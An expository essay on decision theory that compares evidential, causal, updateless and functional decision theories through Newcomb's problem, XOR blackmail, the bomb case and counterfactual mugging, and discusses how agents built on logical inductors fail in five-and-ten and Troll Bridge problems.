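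Let r be the probability that the predictor is right. According to EDT, taking one box is worth r · $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − r) · $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better when r is above 50.05 per cent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a 99 per cent accurate predictor, which under EDT makes one box worth $990,000 and both worth $11,000.

According to CDT, her act can't change what is already in the box. If p is her probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth p · $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth p · $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, even if the predictor has never been wrong.

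Causalists often add that taking both boxes dominates taking one, since it pays more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory has its own version of dominance. Taking both is better if we hold the contents of the box fixed, but taking one is better if we hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. Each choice is optimal by the formula that recommends it, so we can't use either formula to rank the theories neutrally.

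### One-boxers are richer

With the 99 per cent predictor, a thousand people who take one box leave with about $990 million between them, and a thousand who take both leave with about $11 million. Everyone can work this out in advance. Evidentialists therefore have a rude question for causalists, which David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*

Lewis, a causalist, answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. James Joyce, another causalist, argues that someone who takes both boxes makes the best of her situation. If the opaque box is empty, taking it alone would have left her with nothing.

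Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities, because most one-boxers walk into a room with $1,001,000 in it and most two-boxers into one with $1,000. Chloe eventually judges people by how much wealth their choices create, and taking both boxes always creates $1,000 more.

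Lewis showed that there is no problem in which a predictor openly rewards whatever EDT considers irrational, so causalists can't use one to answer the argument from riches. Once the predictor has convincingly announced a reward for some choice, making that choice is good news about the reward, so EDT recommends it. This supports EDT less than it seems to, because the argument measures success by the average winnings of people who make a given choice, which is the quantity EDT maximises. AIXI similarly gets the top score on a measure of intelligence built from its own equations. *Richness and rationality*, a 2018 paper by Adam Bales, concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock.

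Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to break the deadlock by describing predictors that could really exist. A predictor could be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time by using ordinary statistical patterns that link people's choices to, say, their age and education. Neal thinks that once people picture this clearly, they will see that they should take both boxes. But an evidentialist can accept every detail of the scenario and still favour taking one box because of the average winnings. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000.

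Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor, by contrast, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. Suppose she considers the two equally likely and wants the real person to get rich. Taking one box then has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to put a million dollars in the box, and a 50 per cent chance of forgoing an extra $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box too. The theories no longer conflict for predictors of that kind, but they still do for all cruder ones.

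### Paying for good news

Causalists have their own cases against EDT, the best known of which is the smoking lesion problem. It imagines a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent risk. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem: EDT values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. It therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be bad news. Lewis, who set out a version of CDT in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

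The usual defence of EDT is that the agent can feel the craving, or "tickle", through which the lesion works. Once she knows that she has the craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette, so EDT permits her to smoke. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a suitable process of deliberation can produce the self-knowledge this defence needs. But the same defence can make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an evidentialist who accepts that can no longer support EDT by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer.

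Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory (EDT), but they still advise philosophers to stop using the smoking lesion example against it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The example therefore requires an agent who lives among people who decide differently from her and who doesn't know that they do.

Their preferred case is XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exactly one of these is true". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. Suppose the chance of termites is 1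 per cent.

| | Termites (1 per cent) | No termites (99 per cent) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Once she has the letter, she should pay according to EDT, because paying would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has termites and loses $1 million. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and being someone who pays costs her $990 on average. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she would still pay even if she knew everything about her own mind.

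In the original version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the victim is an AI system that trades shares. It has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. If the system follows EDT, it pays 99.6 per cent of the time.

An evidentialist could repeat the argument from riches. Of the homeowners who receive a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The refusers come out ahead only if we count everybody, including those who never receive a letter, and comparing winnings does not determine which group we should count.

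### A money pump for causalists

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist loses money she could have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so a buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it one time in four and loses 25 cents on average.

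A causalist buys one anyway. She knows that at most one of the boxes is empty, so her probabilities that each contains money add up to at least 100 per cent, and one of them must be at least 50 per cent. That box seems to her to be worth at least $1.50, and it costs $1.

The loss becomes certain if the boxes go on sale on Tuesday, after a prediction made on Sunday, and the seller offers on Monday to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causalist can predict her own behaviour as well as anyone else can, so she expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. She therefore pays the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by declining both offers, as an evidentialist would.

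The seller needs very little accuracy, which matters because causalists might object that nobody could predict them well enough. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. The causalist still expects to gain at least a cent, but loses about a cent on average. People are predictable enough for that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, she can predict it perfectly.

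Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that a causalist should use the probabilities she has at the moment of choice. As she leans towards one box, she becomes more confident that it is empty, which pushes her back towards the other, so she stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she has an even chance of finding the $3, gains 50 cents on average and does better than an evidentialist. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz sees no appeal in the view that buying a box would then be right, but could accept that no option is rational. Paying 20 cents on Monday would be a sensible precaution for someone who expected to choose badly on Tuesday.

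In *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to risk aversion in cases of this kind, and regards it as an open problem how causalists should respond to unstable decisions in general.

CDT can also be repaired, for example by having the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. One set makes the first box look empty and another makes the second look empty, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, she still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more under every set.

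Another repair is to follow whatever plan CDT would have recommended before the first decision. This avoids the certain loss, but makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. If the agent had a choice to make before the predictor examined her, such as whether to eat a peppermint, the best plan at that point would have included taking one box, so she would take one. Without that earlier choice, she would take both.

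The single-choice version, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, is a serious problem for the simple version of the theory. But the repair with several sets of probabilities lets a causalist escape the trap and still take both boxes. Money pumps don't consistently favour one side, since the Sleeping Beauty bets can exploit an evidential reasoner.

### Choosing a policy before looking

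EDT and CDT both do badly on some problems. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. Once she sees the million, both theories recommend taking everything. The predictor knows this, so agents who follow either theory almost always find the large box empty.

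The same thing happens to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Under either theory, he would have no reason to pay once he was there, so the driver leaves him behind.

In both cases, the agent would have been glad to bind herself beforehand. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this unnecessary. The agent considers whole policies and chooses the one with the highest value of

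Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

where π is a policy and P contains her probabilities before she observed anything. She then does whatever that policy prescribes for what she has seen. In XOR blackmail she refuses to pay, because $10,000 is less than $10,990.

Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, is a closely related theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into acts. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world show the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate prediction matches the agent's choice because the predictor has computed the same function. When the agent imagines choosing differently, she therefore also imagines a different prediction. She takes one box in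 Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the function. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes because whether she has the lesion does not depend on the function.

Nobody has fully worked out how to imagine a function giving a different output from the one it gives. If the function outputs "one box", then the claim that it outputs "two boxes" is mathematically false, and there is no accepted theory of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say this may be the largest open problem for FDT.

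The advantage of judging policies in advance is clearest in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But when the predictor asks for the money, the agent knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing in return. EDT and CDT tell her to keep her $100, and updateless decision theory tells her to pay. Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, counts refusal as a flaw, because an agent who would refuse has a reason to change herself before the toss.

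In a comment on an online critique of FDT, Abram Demski says that by the updateless criterion, an agent succeeds if she gets the highest expected value according to her own prior. This criterion is at least precise, but it adds a third theory that is optimal by its own measure, and it also leads to recommendations that most people find absurd.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb there only if the simulation chose the right-hand box. The predictor left a note saying that it had predicted "right", and its error rate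 was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

FDT tells her to take the left-hand box. Someone with a policy of going left almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. In advance, that policy is better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion. But this agent can see the bomb, so if she goes left, she burns to death, and the predictor has made an error that it makes only once in a trillion trillion predictions. EDT and CDT both tell her to pay the $100.

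MacAskill thinks any acceptable decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain of what each option will bring should choose the best one. FDT violates this principle here, and MacAskill considers its recommendation worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

Demski replies that the example only makes sense when considered alongside the other possible outcomes. A decision problem should come with a description of how agents get into it, and we should judge a policy by how it does over that whole process. On this view, going left is an excellent policy, and MacAskill has asked only about the one case in a trillion trillion where it turns out badly. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also defends FDT, arguing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

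MacAskill objects to judging by the prior even in everyday cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by her prior, she should order avocado. Demski convincingly replies that a policy can prescribe different orders for different discoveries, and "order whichever you turn out to like" is the best policy even by the old probabilities. But this reply doesn't help in the bomb case, where the best policy prescribes the left-hand box even to someone who can see that it will kill her.

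Another commenter pointed out that the example is ambiguous. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one can pay the $100 without changing the prediction, and updateless decision theory recommends that she do so. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person would still pay, because she has her life to lose if she is real and nothing to lose if she is the simulation. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this might not matter for an AI system but could matter for humans, who are probably selfish in this way.

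Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises similar objections with milder examples. In one, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, once. FDT tells him to refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left a known refuser alone. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. In another example, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than someone in the same position who follows causal decision theory.

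A commenter objected that some of these situations are logically impossible if the predictor is perfect, since it would never blackmail someone who would refuse to pay. Schwarz answered that he had in mind predictors who occasionally err. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequences of such errors. In one of their examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. Under FDT, the victim should then refuse, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the victim should pay.

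Schwarz concedes that calling the theory's advice insane is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### What makes a problem fair?

Any decision theory does badly if someone punishes its followers. A mind reader could also give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who picks the alphabetically first option, but that would not make either rule good. A natural response is to compare theories only on fair problems. Benson-Tilsen defines a fair problem as one in which an agent's success depends only on its actions, and requires a good agent to do as well as any other agent on every fair problem.

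Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory.

Schwarz objects that the ranking changes with the meaning of "depends". If it refers to what the agent's act is evidence for, EDT often does better than FDT. If it refers to what the act causes, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the winnings also depend on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect, so two people can both take only the opaque box and leave with different amounts. FDT comes out ahead if winnings count as depending on the agent's decision function, but only people who already accept something like FDT have a reason to read the definition that way.

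The definition also depends on what counts as the same act. Suppose two people face counterfactual mugging and the coin lands heads. Neither does anything, but one receives $10,000 and the other receives nothing, because only one of them would have paid after tails. If an act is something a person actually does, the problem is unfair, because they acted alike and got different rewards, but if an act is a whole policy, they acted differently and the problem is fair. Defining acts as policies also makes the bomb problem fair, and a theory that picks the policy with the highest expected payoff then can't do worse on average than any other, because we have defined fairness to suit it.

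FDT also requires a way to tell when two machines compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks no physical fact settles such questions, so none settles whether a predictor has run the agent's own decision procedure.

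Yudkowsky and Soares themselves found another difficulty with fairness. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent can never avoid it, while a causalist sometimes can. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT agent with a causalist who has to act differently from a copy of a causalist to avoid punishment. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

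Another possible test is whether a theory recommends its own continued use. CDT fails it in an example from Soares and Fallenstein, in which a program that follows CDT is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. After the copying, CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting. Joyce and other causalists see nothing wrong with this, because the program loses its influence over the copy once the copy is made. The test is also too easy to pass, since an agent that refuses every change to itself passes however badly it decides.

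Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone should be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed another theory. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to characters, so it can be right to become the sort of person who would pay the driver for a rescue from the desert, but still irrational to hand over the money once safe in the city.

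Schwarz suggests building causalists who care about other people, or who are too proud to give in to blackmail. They would cooperate with their copies and refuse to pay blackmailers, and would miss out only on the million in Newcomb's problem, which hardly ever arises. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, without asking how the agents got into them. By that test, selfish causalists generally do better than selfish followers of FDT, but Schwarz admits he can't prove it is the better test.

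A tournament between programs that can read each other's code is not clearly a more objective test, because no program is best against every opponent. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one opponent cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with a program that always defects, and another cooperates only with programs that would defect against that program. Both opponents respond only to how an entrant would behave, not to how it decides. No entrant can meet both conditions, so every entrant gets at most 1 point against one of these opponents, where some other program would get 3.

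## Why does good logical belief not produce good decisions?

Both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) need probabilities for what will follow from each act. Philosophers usually just stipulate these, for example by saying that a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A program has to work them out, including some about its own behaviour. That behaviour follows from its code, so predicting it is a mathematical problem, and a logical inductor seems the obvious tool. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's probabilities, and it learns to predict itself. Researchers began building agents on logical inductors soon after the theory appeared in 2016, and found that such an agent can fail when choosing between five dollars and ten.

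### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent chooses every day between taking $5 and taking $10. It looks up how much its logical inductor expects it to gain from each option, and takes the option with the higher figure. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, described a logical inductor with which this agent ends up taking the $5 forever.

The construction uses conditional bets, which are void if the condition fails. Someone who bets that a horse will win if it rains gets her stake back if the day stays dry. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day it bets that the agent will gain $5 if it takes $5, and that the agent will gain nothing if it takes $10. The other traders have too little money to move the prices of these bets, so the agent expects $5 from the first option and nothing from the second, and takes the $5. The trader's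 bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

The inductor's beliefs about what actually happens are accurate. To estimate what taking the $10 would bring, it divides the price of "the agent takes $10 and gains nothing" by the price of "the agent takes $10". Both prices tend to zero, as they should. If they are 0.9 and 1 millionths of a dollar, neither is wrong by more than a millionth of a dollar, but the inductor is 90 per cent sure that taking the $10 would bring nothing. AIXI with a dogmatic prior was stuck for a similar reason, since it never tested its belief that acting differently would lead to hell.

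A commenter proposed adding traders who keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't hurt the rich trader, who loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 occasionally. He also defended using such a contrived trader. He argued that a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse in detail, so one often has to consider the worst case, and he expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones.

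The construction may not work exactly as stated. In this example, a short proof shows that taking $10 pays $10. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, another trader can wait for that proof and then buy as many shares in the proved sentence as it can name, because the inductor's budget rule only scales down bets that might lose. Those purchases would outweigh the rich trader's bets. The essay also conjectures that the order in which proofs arrive could make any logical inductor settle on either sum. Eisenstat likewise thinks that an inductor would get this example right if it became certain of each theorem as soon as it was proved. But an agent usually has to learn from experience what its actions lead to, with no proof to correct it.

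In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried having the traders make a separate prediction for each action the agent might take. The market still scores the traders only on the action the agent does take, so Benson-Tilsen expects the same trouble.

### Proofs that make themselves true

An agent that relies only on proofs can also end up with the $5. Suppose it looks for a proof of what each choice would pay and acts on the first one it finds. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. The agent can reason this way about its own code, so it can prove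 that if S is provable, S is true.

The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. That condition holds here, so there is a proof of S, and if the agent's search reaches it first, the agent takes the $5. Researchers call this a spurious proof. The axioms are sound, but S is true only because the agent believed it.

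One remedy is for the agent to go through all the proofs and take the action with the highest proven payoff, since it will then also find the proof that taking the $10 pays $10. Another is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If S were provable, the agent could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10, so the argument for S fails. As long as the axioms are consistent, the agent never has to apply the rule.

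### Exploring at random

A logical inductor assigns probabilities, so the corresponding rule is to take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, such as 1 per cent. The inductor can't predict on which days the rule will apply. The rich trader's bets about the $10 are now sometimes settled, and it loses them. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the $10 on all but about 1 per cent of days.

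Exploration costs this agent about five cents a day. Another agent could lose everything by exploring, as do the versions of AIXI that must try every action. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, rejects forced exploration because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. Demski would rather have an agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk.

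Garrabrant thinks exploration has a bigger problem. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule forced it to, and the consequences may differ. For example, the agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to predict its move and match it. If both are cooperating and the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict the defection and cooperates. Defecting therefore looks better for the agent, and it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent's random defections never show it that its habit of defecting caused the opponent to defect.

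### The evidential agent takes both boxes

Demski worked out a version of Newcomb's problem in which this effect is easy to calculate. The predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows exactly as much about the agent as the agent does. If p is the inductor's probability that the agent will take one box, the agent gets

10p − 1 if it takes one box, and 10p if it takes both.

Always taking one box would make p equal to 1 and earn 9 points every time. Always taking both would make p equal to 0 and earn nothing.

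The evidential version of the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. It takes both boxes, although EDT is supposed to take one, because it can look up p before it acts and exploration doesn't change p. The inductor can't tell when the agent will explore, so p stays the same when it does.

| Probability p of one-boxing | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both |
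|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 5 |
| 1 per cent | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Taking both boxes pays one point more in every row, and the agent's experience confirms this each time it explores. Demski proved that the agent converges to taking both. As it does, p falls, and so does the payoff. The inductor is right about every round, but the agent ends up earning almost nothing, when always taking one box would have earned 9.

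This isn't specific to logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) that estimate a value for each action. They proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the learner follows that policy. In Demski's problem, steady one-boxing is not ratifiable, because someone known to take one box would get 10 points by taking both.

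### The causal agent pays the blackmailer

The causal version of the agent judges each action only by occasions when the agent was exploring. This is meant to remove the correlations that people should ignore according to causal decision theory. In a randomised trial, a doctor similarly assigns patients to a treatment by lot so that nothing about the patients can explain the result.

In Demski's version of XOR blackmail, there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which the agent loses 2 points, and the blackmailer demands 1 point. As with the termite letter, he writes only if there is a disaster or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that always refuses loses 0.02 points a round on average, and one that always pays loses 1.01.

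CDT is supposed to refuse, but Demski proved that the agent converges to paying. When the agent gets a letter and explores, it finds that there is no disaster and it loses 1 point whenever it happens to pay, while the disaster has struck and it loses 2 whenever it happens to refuse. A doctor who saw data like these in a randomised trial would conclude that the treatment works. Here the randomisation fails because the blackmailer foresees the random choices too and decides accordingly whether to write.

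So the evidential agent takes both boxes and the causal agent gives in to blackmail, the opposite of what their names suggest. Demski nevertheless argues that they are faithful versions of the two theories. The usual view that evidential decision theory takes one box assumes that the choice gives the agent evidence about the prediction. As in the tickle defence, an agent that already knows its own policy learns nothing new from its choice. An agent that learns about causes by experiment will treat its action as influencing the predictor if the predictor knows more about that action in advance than the agent does. On Demski's account, both agents' decisions depend on how much the predictor knows. They take one box if the predictor is perfect and two boxes if it knows no more than they do. They pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one. He didn't prove all of this, and he assumes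 that the world responds to an explored action as it would to a chosen one.

Demski later noticed that an agent of this kind can also refuse a perfect blackmailer, for what he called an absurdly bad reason. Suppose the agent explores by taking a different action whenever it is more than 99 per cent sure which one it will take, and that a disaster happens in only one round in a million. If the agent paid in at least 1 per cent of all rounds, then for every letter sent because of a disaster, at least 10,000 would be sent because the agent was going to pay. On receiving a letter, it would therefore be over 99.99 per cent sure that it was about to pay, and the exploration rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and usually doesn't write, so the agent keeps its money.

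The same rule makes the agent fail in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees that the large box is full only when it is going to take that box alone. After this happens enough times, it becomes sure that it will take only the large box whenever it sees that box full, so the rule makes it take both. The predictor foresees this, and from some point on the agent finds the large box empty every time.

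### Knowing too much to choose a policy

Updateless decision theory would avoid the poor result in these problems by choosing a policy from the agent's prior, before it learned anything. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that nobody knows how to do this when the agent's knowledge comes from calculation.

In his example, a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows its value, but a very powerful predictor doesn't. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

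| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if the bit is 0, otherwise $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that knows the bit never follows the second policy. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so it takes the $10. If the bit is 1, its choice now has no effect on what it would have done with a 0, so it also takes the $10. Before learning the bit, it would have paid to commit itself to the second policy. Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone who wants to be able to keep a secret may have to be evasive even when she has nothing to hide, and poker players often play a weak hand like a strong one.

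If the bit comes from a coin toss, the agent can use the probabilities it had before the toss. If the bit depends on a distant digit of π that the agent has already calculated, the agent needs the probability it would give the digit if it hadn't done the calculation. A Bayesian can go back to its prior, but a logical inductor doesn't start from a prior and condition on what it observes. Its prices change as traders win and lose, so it can only go back to earlier prices, and those from the first billion days may be nonsense.

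Garrabrant reports that using a universal prior over logical theories doesn't work either. A short program prints the digits of π, so a hypothesis in which the digits match π up to some point and then differ takes more bits to describe. The prior therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the correct digit before anyone has calculated it, and almost none to the case the agent wanted to consider.

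*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) suggests a compromise in which the agent runs its inductor for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy for responding to later ones. For example, the agent might use the prices of day 1,000 to choose how it will respond to those of day 1,000,000. This handles several of the standard problems, but somebody has to choose the early day. If it is too early, the prices are chaotic, and if it is too late, the inductor has already determined the digit. One commenter suggested using an even earlier market to choose how to use the early one, but somebody would still have to choose the day for that market. Demski did not expect the method to yield the kind of insight a real solution would.

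### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule and exploration were both meant to give an agent sensible beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Eisenstat found a problem in which they have the opposite effect, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. In the simplest version, "a dumb reason" means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes it is consistent, so the agent could just cross.

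The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing has a payoff above −10. Suppose it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, but it crosses anyway. Then it must also have proved that crossing has a better result. Arithmetic can verify that the agent crosses, so arithmetic proves two incompatible claims about the payoff and is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent, so crossing does lead to an explosion. The agent has therefore shown that if the claim "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove the claim itself, so it doesn't cross.

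This agent's refusal to cross is unsurprising, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski is troubled by its certainty that the bridge would blow up, as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across. One reader thought the reasoning was sane. To cross, the agent would have to have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it shouldn't cross. Demski replied that this is like a chess player rejecting a move because only a madman would make it, before she has looked at what the move leads to. The move may be good, and look mad only because she avoids it.

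In a version with probabilities, the agent does make the wrong choice. It follows the chicken rule by crossing if its probability of crossing is zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if it crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, though one would expect it to weigh the small chance of an explosion against the 10 points. It would stay put even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, and no matter how unlikely it thought the chicken rule was to apply.

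The troll can also punish exploration. An agent with a logical inductor might then cross successfully for years, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Demski gives this result without the details of the proof. A simple reinforcement learner is better off in one respect, because if it starts out believing that crossing is good, nothing ever changes that belief. Demski calls the situation a catch-22 because agents without the chicken rule are misled by spurious proofs, but the rule itself makes the proof about the troll possible.

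Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, was aimed at Garrabrant's proposal that what would really follow from an action is whatever has a much shorter proof than its opposite. If the agent checks only proofs up to some length, the proof that crossing ends badly is short, while any proof that it ends well is too long for the agent to find. By Garrabrant's test, crossing really would lead to disaster. The essay locates the mistake in the step where the proof assumes that the agent crosses and infers that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded. This step is valid logic, but it reasons from the action back to its cause. It treats crossing as a symptom, like the reasoning that makes people give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

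### Two ways across

A Löbian argument needs a link from "this is provable" to "this is true". At the bridge, the agent supplies that link because it would believe a proof of an explosion and act on it. *Passing Troll Bridge* breaks the link by changing the market. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader that sees a proof can buy unlimited shares in the proved sentence, which forces the price up. The modified market limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. One trader, the enforcer, starts with a large budget and buys shares in "the agent crosses safely" whenever they cost less than about 51 cents. Most of these shares turn out to be worth a dollar, so traders who bet against safe crossing tend to go broke. Even if a proof of an explosion appeared, the enforcer could outbid anyone who relied on it, and the agent would still cross. Löb's theorem therefore no longer applies, and the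 agent keeps crossing except when it explores.

The result assumes that news about crossings arrives in an unbiased order, and it relies on a conjecture about gamblers' chances of ruin. The modified market is not a logical inductor, because its prices approach the truth so slowly that a trader could exploit it by making ever larger bets on proved sentences. It still has all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016. So a reasoner that narrowly fails the criterion for belief makes the better decision. The essay calls the method a horrible hack. Demski objects to letting an agent take proofs less seriously in this one case, because taking them more seriously again would always be an improvement by the standards of good belief, and would stop the agent from crossing.

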